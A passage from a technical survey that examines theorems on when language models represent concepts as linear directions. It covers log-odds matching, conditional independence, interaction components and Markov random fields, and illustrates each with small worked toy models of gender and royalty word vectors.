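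Jiang and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for a model that has "learned correct log-odds". But it requires both an accurate model and data in which the correct odds of female to male stay the same whatever else the context fixes. Independent concepts meet the requirement on the data in every context that allows the two tokens. The nurse example violates it, so a more accurate model would violate the condition more clearly. The condition consists of one equation for each combination of an open context and a pair, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 equations for two concepts and about 13 billion for fourteen. Jiang and colleagues call it "stringent" to require matching log-odds under every possible conditioning.

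The projection is needed because some log-odds are infinite. After "She is a", "king" has probability zero, so the logarithm of the ratio of "queen" to "king" has no finite value for the model to match. Such contexts set no exact target for the difference vector, so Jiang and colleagues discard the directions that only these contexts can reach.

### The proof

The log-odds identity turns the condition into a statement about inner products. For every open context d and every c,

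f(d) · Δ(c) = κ

Any vector s in the span S is a weighted sum of open context vectors, s = a₁ f(d₁) + … + aₙ f(dₙ). Its inner product with a difference vector is the same weighted sum of inner products, all of which equal κ:

s · Δ(c) = κ (a₁ + … + aₙ)

The right-hand side doesn't contain c, so every vector in S has the same inner product with "queen" minus "king" as with "woman" minus "man".

It remains to recover the projected vectors from these inner products. Choose perpendicular vectors u₁, …, uₖ of length 1 that span S, to serve as coordinate axes. The coordinate of ΠΔ(c) along an axis is the inner product of that axis with Δ(c), because the part that the projection removes is perpendicular to every axis in S. By the previous step, none of these coordinates depends on c. Adding them up gives

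ΠΔ(c) = κ v

where v depends only on the open context vectors. All the projected difference vectors are therefore multiples of v, which completes the proof.

This is the same argument used to derive parallelograms in word2vec, with contexts in place of neighbouring words. But the contexts that do not determine gender need not span the whole space, so the theorem is weaker.

Jiang and colleagues renumbered the result as Theorem 3.2 in the version published at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, but kept the statement, projection and proof from the first version. Jiang's doctoral dissertation, *Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations* (2025), repeats all three. Each version has the same small sign error. The proof defines the difference vector with the opposite sign from the main text, and one line then equates its inner product with that of its negative.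 Correcting the line reverses the sign for every pair, so the vectors remain parallel.

### A worked example

In the table above, the odds of male to female are 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 for commoners and 0.12/0.08 = 1.5 for royals, so the log-odds are 0.405 in both cases. Since the difference vectors run from male to female, κ is −0.405. The corresponding constant for royal against common is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386.

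Three dimensions are enough for a model that reproduces the table.

| Token | Token vector |
|---|---|
| man | (0, 0, 0) |
| woman | (−0.405, 0, 1) |
| king | (−1.386, 1, 0) |
| queen | (−1.386 − 0.405, 1, 1) |

Every context vector has a 1 as its first entry. The second entry is 10 if the context fixes "royal", −10 if it fixes "common" and 0 if it leaves royalty open. The third entry is 10 for female, −10 for male and 0 if the context leaves gender open. "I saw a" leaves both open, so its vector is (1, 0, 0), and its inner products with the four token vectors are 0, −0.405, −1.386 and −1.792. Their exponentials are 1, 0.667, 0.25 and 0.167, and dividing by the total of 2.083 gives 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. In the other contexts, some of the correct probabilities are zero, which a softmax can't reach exactly, but the model's probabilities are within 0.0003 of the correct ones.

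"Queen" minus "king" is (−0.405, 0, 1), and so is "woman" minus "man". Three types of context leave gender open:

- "I saw a", with the vector (1, 0, 0)
- "The ruler of a kingdom is a", with the vector (1, 10, 0)
- "The peasant is a", with the vector (1, −10, 0)

Each of the three context vectors has an inner product of −0.405 with both difference vectors, so log-odds matching holds exactly. The context vectors span the plane in which the third entry is zero. Projecting the difference vectors onto this plane sets their third entry to zero and leaves (−0.405, 0, 0) for both pairs, which is a multiple of v = (1, 0, 0).

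### What the proof gives beyond the statement

The theorem states that the projected difference vectors are parallel, but the proof shows that they are equal, since κv is the same for every pair. This matters because parallel vectors can point in opposite directions. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a case in which the difference vectors for shape lie on one line but point in opposite directions for the two colours. The definition of linear encoding excludes such cases. Equal vectors satisfy it unless they are zero, and they also form the parallelogram that exact analogies require, but both results hold only within S.

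The proof also works under the weaker condition that different pairs have the same log-odds in each context, even if those log-odds vary between contexts. Suppose that "The nurse is a" raises the odds of female to male to 9 to 1 for both pairs, so that the log-odds are 2.20 instead of −0.405. The inner product of this context vector with each difference vector is then 2.20, so the projections remain equal. Ethayarajh et al. used the same condition for word vectors. The proportionality criterion from Marconato et al. is weaker still.

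The proof needs only enough equations for their context vectors to span S. If two difference vectors have equal inner products with those context vectors, they have equal inner products with every vector in S. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 well-chosen contexts would be enough, even if the text contained millions of types.

If the log-odds of two pairs differ only slightly in each context, their projected difference vectors can still be far apart along directions in which the context vectors hardly vary. In the example, suppose we divide the second entry of every context vector by 100 and multiply the second entry of every token vector by 100. The predictions stay the same, and the context vector for "The ruler of a kingdom is a" becomes (1, 0.1, 0). If we then raise the second entry of "queen" from 100 to 100.5, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in this context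 rise from −0.405 to −0.355, and the probability of "queen" rises from 40% to 41%. But the projected difference vector for "king" and "queen" is now (−0.405, 0.5, 0), while the one for "man" and "woman" is still (−0.405, 0, 0), so the angle between them is 51 degrees.

A model could therefore predict well but still have poorly aligned difference vectors. To use the theorem to guarantee alignment in trained models, we would need to know how widely their context vectors spread in each direction of S, as well as how accurate their log-odds are.

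### Base rates and balanced concepts

If a concept's two values are equally common, κ is log 1 = 0. Every difference vector is then perpendicular to every open context vector, and its projection onto S is zero. The theorem still holds, because the zero vector counts as parallel to everything, but it no longer provides a direction. In the example, making half of all tokens female changes both gender differences to (0, 0, 1), and the projection removes the only nonzero entry.

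For a given set of context vectors, the length of the projected vector is proportional to the size of κ, so it shrinks gradually to zero as the odds approach even. The theorem therefore controls a smaller part of a concept's difference vector when the concept is more balanced. If 49% of tokens are female, κ is −0.04, and the projected difference in the example is a tenth as long as it was at 40%.

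When κ isn't zero, v is the only vector in S that has an inner product of 1 with every open context vector, so it can't distinguish these contexts from each other. It acts like the constant term in a regression, and the model uses it to store the concept's base rate.

In the example, the royalty differences "king" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" are both (−1.386, 1, 0). The contexts that leave royalty open have a zero as their second entry, so the projection sets the difference's second entry to zero. The result, (−1.386, 0, 0), is parallel to the projected gender difference. The theorem thus holds for both concepts and assigns them the same direction, although their full difference vectors are about 72 degrees apart.

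Steering along the shared direction also can't change gender without changing royalty. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the context vector for "I saw a" doubles both log-odds. The probability that the next token is female falls from 40% to 31%, and the probability that it is royal falls from 20% to 6%. Adding (0, 0, 1) instead raises the probability of a female token to 64% and leaves the probability of a royal one at 20%. In this model, the projection removes the direction that changes gender alone.

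Other models could have a more informative v, since v depends on how the context vectors are arranged. But v cannot separate contexts that lean female from contexts that lean male under any arrangement, because matching log-odds with a single constant prevents contexts from leaning either way. The weaker condition allows such leanings because the constant can differ between contexts. The shared projection can then vary with the evidence for gender in a context, which is closer to what researchers usually mean by a gender direction.

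### Contexts that the condition leaves loose

Contexts that settle the concept are the main gap. A fourth entry in each vector shows how much freedom they leave. Let the fourth entry of every context vector repeat its third entry, and use the following token vectors:

| Token | Token vector |
|---|---|
| man | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| woman | (−0.405, 0, 1, 0) |
| king | (−1.386, 1, 0, 0) |
| queen | (−1.386 − 0.405, 1, 0, 1) |

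All predictions are the same as before, because the third and fourth entries of a context vector are always equal. Log-odds matching still holds, and the projected gender differences are still equal. But "woman" minus "man" is now (−0.405, 0, 1, 0) and "queen" minus "king" is (−0.405, 0, 0, 1), which are nearly perpendicular, with an angle of 82 degrees between them.

The third and fourth entries are equal in every context, so by Marconato and colleagues' criterion the two difference vectors are still parallel in the part of the space that affects probabilities. A small change to the model makes them non-parallel even there. If the fourth entry is raised from 10 to 20 in the context type that fixes both "royal" and "female", the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in that context rise from 9.6 to 19.6, while those of "woman" over "man" stay at 9.6. The two log-odds are now equal in some contexts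 and unequal in another, so they aren't proportional, and the difference vectors aren't parallel in the relevant part of the space. The change also slightly improves the model's fit, because "queen" is certain in this context and its probability rises from 0.9997 to almost exactly 1.

Neither matching log-odds nor accurate prediction makes the full difference vectors parallel. They fail to be parallel because of the contexts where gender has the largest effect on the next token. For example, after "She is a", the third entry of the original model adds 10 to the log-odds of "woman" over "man", while the base rate contributes −0.405.

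A second gap is in the condition itself, because log-odds matching applies to every pair of words in every context that leaves gender open, even contexts that rule out both words. "The peasant is a" leaves gender open but rules out "king" and "queen", so the correct ratio of their probabilities is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The three-dimensional model gives "king" about 7 chances in a million and "queen" about 5, which happens to be the required ratio. A model with more dimensions could give "queen" 20 chances in a million and predict text almost equally well, but it would violate the condition. Jiang and colleagues introduce the projection to avoid zero probabilities, but it removes only those that arise when the context settles the concept in question.

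If we keep only the equations for which the data provide a target, each pair has its own set of contexts. "King" and "queen" have "I saw a" and "The ruler of a kingdom is a", while "man" and "woman" have "I saw a" and "The peasant is a". The two pairs share only the "I saw a" type of context, so their difference vectors must have only one inner product in common. Pairs that differ in fewer of the other concepts share more contexts. The full theorem therefore depends partly on how a model ranks tokens to which it assigns almost no probability, and accurate predictions don't determine that ranking.

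Trained models nevertheless show more parallelism than these arguments imply. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often see it after principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the vectors had large arbitrary components outside the part of the space that affects predictions, those components would dominate the analysis and hide the parallelism, so in practice they must be small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions may happen to leave no room for such components, or that the architecture or the training algorithm favours models without them. Jiang and colleagues focus on the training algorithm and argue that gradient descent aligns the directions that their projection removes.

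## What independence among concepts contributes

The log-odds theorem starts from a condition on a model's probabilities, so it can explain linear encoding only if something about text makes that condition true. Jiang and colleagues propose that joint independence among concepts does this. If royalty, gender and all other concepts are independent in the training data, the probability of a combination is a product with one factor per concept. Switching from male to female then changes only the gender factor, so the log-odds should be the same constant for every pair of words in every context that leaves gender open. This argument works for some combinations of context and word pair, but when there are many concepts it fails for nearly all of them.

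### Compatible and incompatible pairs

A context and a counterfactual pair are compatible if the context allows both tokens in the pair. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" is compatible with "king" and "queen" but not with "man" and "woman". For compatible pairs, the argument is correct. Once the context fixes some concepts, a token's probability is the product of the overall probabilities of its values for the rest. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels every factor except the one for gender, which leaves 0.4/0.6.

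For incompatible pairs, the true ratio is zero divided by zero, so independence can't justify log-odds matching. Matching then becomes an assumption about how the model extrapolates to words that the data exclude.

Each concept other than gender can have three values in the context (0, 1 or unknown) and two in the word pair, and four of these six combinations are compatible. With two concepts, gender and one other, independence therefore justifies four of the theorem's six equations. With fourteen concepts, it justifies only about 0.5% of them, or (4/6)^13. Jiang and colleagues' separate theorem on perpendicular directions does not need the remaining equations, because it requires accurate probabilities only for compatible pairs.

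If only compatible pairs count, the proof guarantees only that two difference vectors are equal within the span of the contexts compatible with both pairs. With fourteen concepts, each gender pair is compatible with 2^13 = 8,192 types of context that leave gender open, but two pairs that differ in all thirteen other concepts share only one such type.

This is not enough to guarantee a common direction, even if the concepts are independent and the model predicts almost perfectly. The earlier example, in which 20% of tokens are royal and 40% are female, shows this if "royal" and "common" have separate entries in the context vector. Every context vector starts with 1. The second entry is 10 if the context fixes "royal", the third is 10 if it fixes "common", and the fourth is 10 for female and −10 for male. All other entries are zero.

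| Token | Token vector |
|---|---|
| man | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| woman | (−0.405, −1, 0, 1) |
| king | (−1.386, 1, −1, 0) |
| queen | (−1.386 − 0.405, 1, −2, 1) |

This model gets all probabilities right to within 0.0003, and its log-odds of female to male are exactly −0.405 for every compatible pair. But "woman" minus "man" is (−0.405, −1, 0, 1), while "queen" minus "king" is (−0.405, 0, −1, 1). Projecting them onto the span of the contexts that do not specify gender removes the fourth entry, and the remaining vectors are 82 degrees apart. They share only the first entry, which "I saw a" determines. The −1 entries, where they differ, matter only in contexts that exclude both words of the pair.

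### Independence given every input

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) start from the model's probabilities instead of the data's. A softmax never gives a probability of zero, so every ratio of probabilities is defined. They study vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image by the inner product of their vectors. The image is the input, and the captions combine several factors, such as a colour and an object. The same mathematics applies to a language model if contexts are the inputs and tokens are the combinations of factors.

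Trager and colleagues call a set of vectors decomposable if each one is a sum with one part per factor:

g(c) = g₁(c₁) + g₂(c₂) + … + gₖ(cₖ)

They prove that, if the input vectors span the space, the vectors are decomposable if and only if the factors are conditionally independent given every input. Independence here concerns only the listed combinations, not the rest of the vocabulary, and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

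The proof is short for the four words. Royalty and gender are independent in a context x exactly when

p(queen | x) p(man | x) = p(king | x) p(woman | x)

After "I saw a", for example, 0.08 × 0.48 and 0.12 × 0.32 are both 0.0384. Taking logarithms and inserting the softmax formula turns this into

f(x) · ( g(queen) − g(king) − g(woman) + g(man) ) = 0

If the token vectors are sums of a royalty part and a gender part, the bracket is zero, so the concepts are independent in every context. Conversely, if the concepts are independent in every context, the bracket is perpendicular to every context vector. When the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the bracket is zero and the four token vectors form a parallelogram.

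For more factors, Trager and colleagues replace each combination's vector with a sum. They start with the average of all the vectors. Then, for each factor, they average the vectors of all combinations that have the same value of that factor, and add the difference between this average and the overall one. Independence makes the log-probability a sum with one term per factor, and this procedure leaves such a sum unchanged. The new vectors therefore have the same inner products with every input as the old ones, and if the inputs span the space, the new vectors equal the old ones.

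The conclusion is stronger than the log-odds theorem's because the full difference vectors are equal, without projection. Like the weaker version of log-odds matching, the condition allows contexts such as "The nurse is a" to favour one gender. If the inputs span only part of the space, the result still holds within that part.

But the theorem requires exact independence even among tiny probabilities, so the problem of incompatible pairs recurs in another form. In the data, only royals can follow "The ruler of a kingdom is a", so gender is trivially independent of royalty. In the four-dimensional model above, however, the bracket is (0, 1, −1, 0), and its inner product with this context vector is 10 instead of 0. The two concepts are strongly dependent in the model, although the dependence involves only words with probabilities of about 0.01% or less. A model can thus give nearly correct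 probabilities without its vectors being close to decomposable.

Decomposable vectors also occupy few dimensions. Each factor contributes one dimension fewer than it has values, and the average adds one more. The vectors for all 16,384 combinations of fourteen binary concepts would therefore fit in 15 dimensions, which arbitrary vectors would almost never do.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that independence given every image may not hold in the real world, and they prove two results under weaker conditions. One is that if the most probable value of each factor for an image doesn't depend on the other factors' values, replacing the caption vectors with their sums of averages leaves the top prediction for that image unchanged. They tried this replacement with CLIP on MIT-States, a set of images labelled with an attribute and an object. The sums required 360 vectors instead of 28,175, and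 accuracy at naming both labels rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, which also has attribute and object labels, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

The other result uses the whole ranking of each factor's values. If, for images in every direction of the space, this ranking never depends on the other factors, the vectors must be decomposable into exact sums. In the four-word case, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" would have inner products of the same sign with every input vector, so each would be a positive multiple of the other. The same would hold for "queen" minus "woman" and "king" minus "man". With both pairs of opposite sides parallel, the four vectors would form a parallelogram. However, the proof needs inputs in every direction, which a finite collection of images or contexts cannot provide.

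### Independent overall, dependent in context

Jiang and colleagues assume that concepts are independent in the data as a whole, while Trager and colleagues assume that they are independent given each input, and neither assumption implies the other.

A context can make two independent concepts depend on each other. One example is "The prize is open to royals and to women, but not to royal women. The winner is a". With the same overall probabilities as before, this leaves "woman" at 0.32 and "king" at 0.12, which become 73% and 27% after rescaling. Both concepts are still uncertain, but anyone who learns that the winner is female can conclude that she isn't royal.

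Weaker evidence has the same effect. Suppose a context makes "woman" and "king" nine times as likely relative to the other two words.

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| With the evidence | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The odds of female to male are now 6 to 1 among commoners but 2 to 27 among royals. For a model to reproduce these odds, the inner product of the bracket from the proof with the context vector must be log(1/81) = −4.39, so the bracket can't be zero. A model with decomposable vectors that gave the right overall chances of a royal winner and of a female winner would give "queen" a probability of 17% instead of 2%.

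The latent concept model of Jiang and colleagues rules out such contexts by assuming that a context matters only through the concept values it fixes. This context fixes neither royalty nor gender, so it belongs to the same type as "I saw a" and must have the same probabilities. Their argument from independence depends heavily on this assumption, because without it joint independence would not ensure log-odds matching even for compatible pairs.

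Concepts can also be dependent overall but independent in every context. Suppose half of all contexts come from news articles, where 10% of people are royal and 20% are female, and half from fairy tales, where 50% are royal and 60% are female. The two concepts are independent within each genre, so queens make up 2% of people in the news and 30% in fairy tales, or 16% overall. Since 30% of people overall are royal and 40% are female, independence overall would give 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. If every context reveals its genre, Trager and colleagues' condition still holds, and the four words form a parallelogram despite the correlation.

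Noise can create dependence too, as Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) show with small transformers in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated text from five independent hidden processes, merging the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. To predict well, a network has to track the posterior over the hidden states. If the processes remain independent given the tokens so far, five separate posteriors are enough, and together they vary in 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for a joint posterior over all combinations of states. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's internal vectors.

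Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. The processes were still independent, but nothing marked which tokens were genuine. Whether a token is informative about one process therefore depends on whether it is informative about the others, which makes the posteriors correlated. Keeping a separate posterior for each process now loses information, but the networks still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, and gradually used more dimensions when there was more. This evidence concerns vectors inside the network, not token vectors, but it suggests that networks tend to represent processes separately at first, even when this makes their predictions less accurate.

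### Interaction components

When vectors aren't exact sums of parts, *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) measures what is left over by splitting each vector into an average, a part for each concept and a part for each combination of concepts. The table shows the four parts of "woman" in the first toy model, where "king" is at (2, 0), "queen" at (2, 1), "man" at (0, 0) and "woman" at (0, 2).

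| Part of "woman" | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | ¼ (woman + man + queen + king) | (1, 0.75) |
| Gender | ¼ (woman − man + queen − king) | (0, 0.75) |
| Royalty | ¼ (woman + man − queen − king) | (−1, 0.25) |
| Royalty and gender jointly | ¼ (woman − man − queen + king) | (0, 0.25) |

The four parts add up to (0, 2). The other three words have the same parts with some signs changed. For "man", the gender part and the joint part have the opposite sign. The joint part is the interaction component of royalty and gender. It equals the bracket from the proof divided by −4, so it is zero exactly when the four words form a parallelogram. In the toy model it is not zero, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" does not equal "queen".

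With more concepts, every set of concepts has its own component, including the empty set, whose component is the overall average. Three concepts therefore have eight components. The component for a given set is the average of the vectors over all concepts outside the set, minus the components of every smaller set contained in it. This remainder depends on all the concepts in the set jointly.

A large interaction component indicates that a combination means something different from the sum of its parts. Trager and colleagues measured this component for 49 attribute-object pairs in a sentence encoder, and found large values for pairs whose words strongly affect each other's meaning. Their 2023 paper gives an example from the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which "house" changes the meaning of "green" in the prompt "a photo of a green house". When they replaced the prompt's vector with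 the sum of its average parts, "green" meant the colour again.

Other researchers have measured how far the vectors in trained models depart from pure sums. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) reconstructs the vectors of held-out attribute combinations by adding concept vectors. This works for word, sentence and knowledge-graph vectors, but some combinations fail consistently across models. In transformers, the sums fit best in the middle-to-late layers and worse in the last layer, although the theorems apply only to vectors that go directly into a softmax. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) finds that the image encoders whose vectors are closest to sums also tend to generalize best to new combinations of concepts. Additive structure is therefore useful in practice, but a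 correlation across models doesn't show that independence in the training data produced that structure.

### The general theorem

Interaction components allow a theorem about any conditional independence among the variables that make up the input and the output. Divide all these variables into three groups, A, B and C. Trager and colleagues prove that A and B are independent given C if and only if

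f_I · g_J = 0

for every set I of input variables and every non-empty set J of output variables that together include at least one variable from A and one from B. Here f_I is the component of the context vector for the set I, and g_J is the component of the token vector for the set J.

This is because the score f(x) · g(y) is the sum of all these inner products, and each inner product is the interaction component of the score for the combined set of variables. Independence means the log-probability is a function of A and C plus a function of B and C, up to a term that depends only on the input, so no component that involves the output can include variables from both A and B. J must be non-empty because the average token vector adds the same amount to every token's score, which does not change the probabilities.

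If only the output has several variables, the theorem applies to each context separately. Two concepts are independent in a context, given all the others, exactly when the context vector is perpendicular to every interaction component that involves both. If the contexts where this holds span the space, those components must be zero, so the two concepts are independent in every other context. If royalty and gender are dependent in even one context, such as the one about the prize, at least one interaction component involving both is nonzero, and every context vector for which they are independent must be perpendicular to it. When two concepts are independent only given a third, each can still interact with the third.

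### Independent clues in the input

The same theorem explains when context vectors are sums of parts, for which a weaker kind of independence is enough. Suppose a context about a monarch can contain two clues about gender. Without either clue, the odds of "queen" to "king" are 2 to 3. One clue multiplies the odds by 3 and the other by 2.

| | Second clue absent | Second clue present |
|---|---|---|
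| First clue absent | 40% | 57% |
| First clue present | 67% | 80% |

The table shows the probability of "queen". These probabilities are not products of one factor per clue, because 0.40 × 0.80 is 0.32, while 0.67 × 0.57 is 0.38. But the odds are such products, so each clue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Trager and colleagues call this "relative causal independence". In formula form, it requires

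p(y | x₁, x₂) = a(y, x₁) b(y, x₂) h(x₁, x₂)

The factor h is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities. Strict causal independence would require h to be 1, which very few softmax models could satisfy because probabilities must sum to 1.

Relative independence holds if and only if every interaction component that involves both clues is orthogonal to every difference between token vectors. If those differences span the space, these components are zero, and adding a clue adds the same vector to the context vector whether or not the other clue is present. The context vectors then form a parallelogram, like the one for words.

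By Bayes' rule, two clues satisfy the condition if they are independent given the next token. The condition fails if one clue changes the effect of the other. For example, "not" raises the odds of "queen" before "male" and lowers them before "female", so no single vector for "not" could have the right effect in both cases.

### Additive structure during training

The theorems describe a model that has already learned the right probabilities. To see what happens during training, Trager and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters to predict one variable from two others, each with ten possible values. They projected the interaction component of the two input variables and the whole context vector onto the span of the differences between token vectors, then measured the first as a fraction of the second. They compared three kinds of data.

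| Data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent given the output, with one token per variable | roughly additive | additive |
| The same, but with the 100 input pairs shuffled | not additive | additive |
| Inputs not independent given the output, with one token per variable | roughly additive | not additive |

When each variable has its own token, additive structure is present before training, while the weights are still random. Trager and colleagues regard this as a useful bias of transformers because it encourages them to process words compositionally. Since the structure can exist before training, finding it in a trained network isn't enough to show that the network learned it from the data.

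Trager and colleagues removed this advantage by shuffling the inputs, assigning each pair of values to another pair of tokens so that neither token revealed either variable on its own. They then measured interactions between the original variables. The additive structure that emerged must have come from the probabilities. When the inputs were not independent given the output, training destroyed the initial additive structure, so the architecture's bias was too weak to preserve it without support from the data.

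The result is less surprising than it looks because of the projection. Ten output tokens have only nine linearly independent differences, and under the theorem, any model that fits the independent data exactly must have additive vectors within those nine dimensions. The experiment confirms that ordinary training gets close enough to an exact fit for this structure to appear. It doesn't test the rest of the context vector, which the predictions don't constrain.

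In the noisy experiments of Shai and colleagues, the networks also used separate parts early in training and gave them up when fitting the data required it. Each token merged the outputs of all five processes, and the separate parts were absent at initialization, so the early preference for them must have come from training and not from the way the text was divided into tokens.

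## Dependent concepts and graphical models

Concepts in real text usually depend on each other. Royal tokens may be male more often than other tokens, and a word for a mammal is always a word for an animal. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by using a Markov random field for the concepts in their latent model. This is a joint distribution with a graph that shows which concepts depend directly on each other. They prove that if a concept has k neighbours in the graph, its projected difference vectors lie in a subspace of dimension at most 2^k. The theorem is correct, but its assumption is so strong that the projected vectors are all equal, so the dimension is at most one. If we instead assume that the graph's independences hold in every context, we get a bound that depends on the graph and is often far below 2^k.

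### Reading a graph of concepts

In a Markov random field, each concept is a node, and two concepts joined by a line are neighbours. Once the values of a concept's neighbours are known, the remaining concepts carry no further information about it.

Suppose the concepts are royal, female and French, with lines connecting royal to female and royal to French. As before, 20% of tokens are royal. Now 30% of royal tokens are female and 10% are French, while 60% of common tokens are female and 50% are French. The table shows the overall probability of each token.

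| | English, male | English, female | French, male | French, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal | king 0.126 | queen 0.054 | roi 0.014 | reine 0.006 |
| Common | man 0.16 | woman 0.24 | homme 0.16 | femme 0.24 |

Within each row, gender and language are independent. For example, women make up 30% of royals in both languages. Across the whole table they are dependent, because 59% of French tokens are female, compared with 51% of English ones. In this example, French tokens are less often royal than English ones, and common tokens are more often female than royal ones, so language predicts gender only through royalty.

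Jiang and colleagues say that their theory also covers directed graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each concept is independent of its non-descendants once its direct causes are known. One can turn a directed graph into an undirected one by connecting any two concepts that have arrows into the same concept, then removing the arrowheads. If the arrows run from royalty to both gender and language, the result is the graph above.

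If the arrows run from gender and from language to royalty, the resulting graph has an extra line between gender and language. Suppose French law bars women from the throne and English law does not. Gender and language can be independent overall, but among rulers, language helps predict gender. The extra line represents this dependence and gives gender two neighbours instead of one.

### When the log-odds change sign

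Two dependent concepts are enough to break the parallelogram. If we leave language aside, the four English words have overall probabilities of 0.32 for "man", 0.48 for "woman", 0.14 for "king" and 0.06 for "queen". These are also the correct probabilities after "I saw a", which specifies neither concept. The log-odds of female to male are log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 for royals and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 for commoners.

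If "queen" minus "king" equalled "woman" minus "man", the two log-odds would be equal in every context. But they have opposite signs after "I saw a", so the four word vectors can't form a parallelogram. The difference vectors can't even be parallel, because by Marconato and colleagues' criterion that would require the ratio of the two log-odds to be the same in every context. The ratio is negative after "I saw a", but not after "She is a", where both log-odds are large and positive.

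A three-dimensional model still reproduces all the probabilities to within 0.0005. The context vectors, such as (1, 10, 0) for "The ruler of a kingdom is a", are the same as in the three-dimensional example for independent concepts, and only the token vectors change.

| Token | Token vector |
|---|---|
| man | (0, 0, 0) |
| woman | (0.405, 0, 1) |
| king | (−0.827, 1, 0) |
| queen | (−1.674, 1, 1) |

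"Queen" minus "king" is (−0.847, 0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" is (0.405, 0, 1), so the angle between them is 62 degrees. They differ only in the first entry, which stores the base rate. The third entry, which responds to evidence about gender, is the same in both.

Gender therefore has no direction in the token vectors, but it has one in the context vectors. The vector for "She is a" minus the vector for "He is a" is (0, 0, 20), and the difference is the same when both contexts also fix "royal". (Later theorems about context vectors allow any dependence among concepts.) Adding (0, 0, 1) to the vector for "I saw a" raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" by 1 each, and raises the probability of a female token from 54% to 76%. It also lowers the probability of a royal token from 20% to 16%, because women in this example are less often royal. Steering one concept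 thus also changes the probability of a dependent concept, even though the odds of "king" over "man" and of "queen" over "woman" stay the same.

### The theorem for Markov random fields

Jiang and colleagues replace the single constant of log-odds matching with one constant for each combination of the neighbours' values. In the gender example, they consider only contexts d that leave gender open and fix all its neighbours. For every such context and every combination c of the other concepts, they assume that

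log( p̂(female c | d) / p̂(male c | d) ) = κ_σ

Here σ stands for the values that d gives the neighbours, and κ_σ is the log-odds of female to male in the data, given those values. If royalty is the only neighbour, the constants are −0.847 and 0.405. The projection Π is now onto the span of these contexts' vectors. (A sentence before the theorem describes the opposite choice of contexts, but the formula and the proof use the ones that fix every neighbour.)

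By their Theorem 10, the projected difference vectors ΠΔ(c), for all c, lie in a subspace of dimension at most 2^k. Without neighbours, k = 0 and the dimension is at most 1, so the vectors are parallel, as in the earlier result. Jiang's dissertation repeats the theorem with the same assumption and proof.

The proof starts as before. By the log-odds identity, f(d) · Δ(c) = κ_σ for every context d in this set. Choose perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ that span the same space as the context vectors, and write each as a weighted sum of context vectors, with weight α(j, d) on f(d) in u_j. The coordinate of ΠΔ(c) along u_j is then the sum of α(j, d) κ_σ over all d. Grouping the contexts by their neighbours' values gives

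ΠΔ(c) = sum over σ of κ_σ v_σ

where v_σ is the sum of α(j, d) u_j over all j and over the contexts d that have the neighbour values σ. There are 2^k possible values of σ, so every projected difference vector lies in the span of 2^k vectors. The proof ends there.

The right-hand side does not depend on c, because the constants κ_σ come from the data and the vectors v_σ come from the context vectors. The sum is therefore the same for every pair of words, so all the projected difference vectors are equal and the subspace has dimension at most one, however many neighbours the concept has.

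The assumption causes this. It lets the log-odds vary between contexts but not between pairs within a context, which is the weaker form of log-odds matching that already makes the projected vectors equal. In the two-concept example, it consists of four equations:

| Context | Log-odds of "queen" over "king" | Log-odds of "woman" over "man" |
|---|---|---|
| "The ruler of a kingdom is a" | −0.847 | −0.847 (no support in the data) |
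| "The peasant is a" | 0.405 (no support in the data) | 0.405 |

Two of the four concern incompatible pairs, where the context rules out both words. When the context is royal, the assumption requires the model to apply the royal odds even to "woman" and "man". If the concepts are dependent, the odds should vary with whether the pair itself is royal, but under the assumption they vary only with whether the context is royal.

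The assumption can also conflict with accurate prediction. In the three-dimensional model, the vector for "I saw a", (1, 0, 0), is the average of (1, 10, 0) and (1, −10, 0), the vectors for the two contexts in the table. If the four equations held, both pairs would have log-odds of −0.221 after "I saw a", the average of −0.847 and 0.405, but the correct values are −0.847 for one pair and 0.405 for the other. A model can satisfy the assumption and still predict correctly after "I saw a" only if that context's vector lies outside the span, where the theorem does not apply.

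If we keep only the equations that the data support, the contradiction disappears, but the conclusion no longer follows. Each context then constrains only pairs with the same neighbour values as the context, so "king" and "queen" share no equations with "man" and "woman". One could get a bound of 2^k by assuming that the log-odds in each context depend on the pair only through its neighbour values. There would then be at most 2^k different projected vectors, one for each combination of those values. Jiang and colleagues may have had this bound in mind, since they cite an experiment on truthfulness as a case in which a concept occupies several dimensions. Their actual assumption leaves only one direction, so it can't explain that experiment.

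### Counting sets of adjacent concepts

The interaction components of Trager and colleagues give a bound that uses the whole graph. In a Markov random field, two concepts that are not neighbours are by definition independent given all the others. If this independence holds in enough contexts for the context vectors to span the space, the theorem on conditional independence implies that every component involving both concepts is zero.

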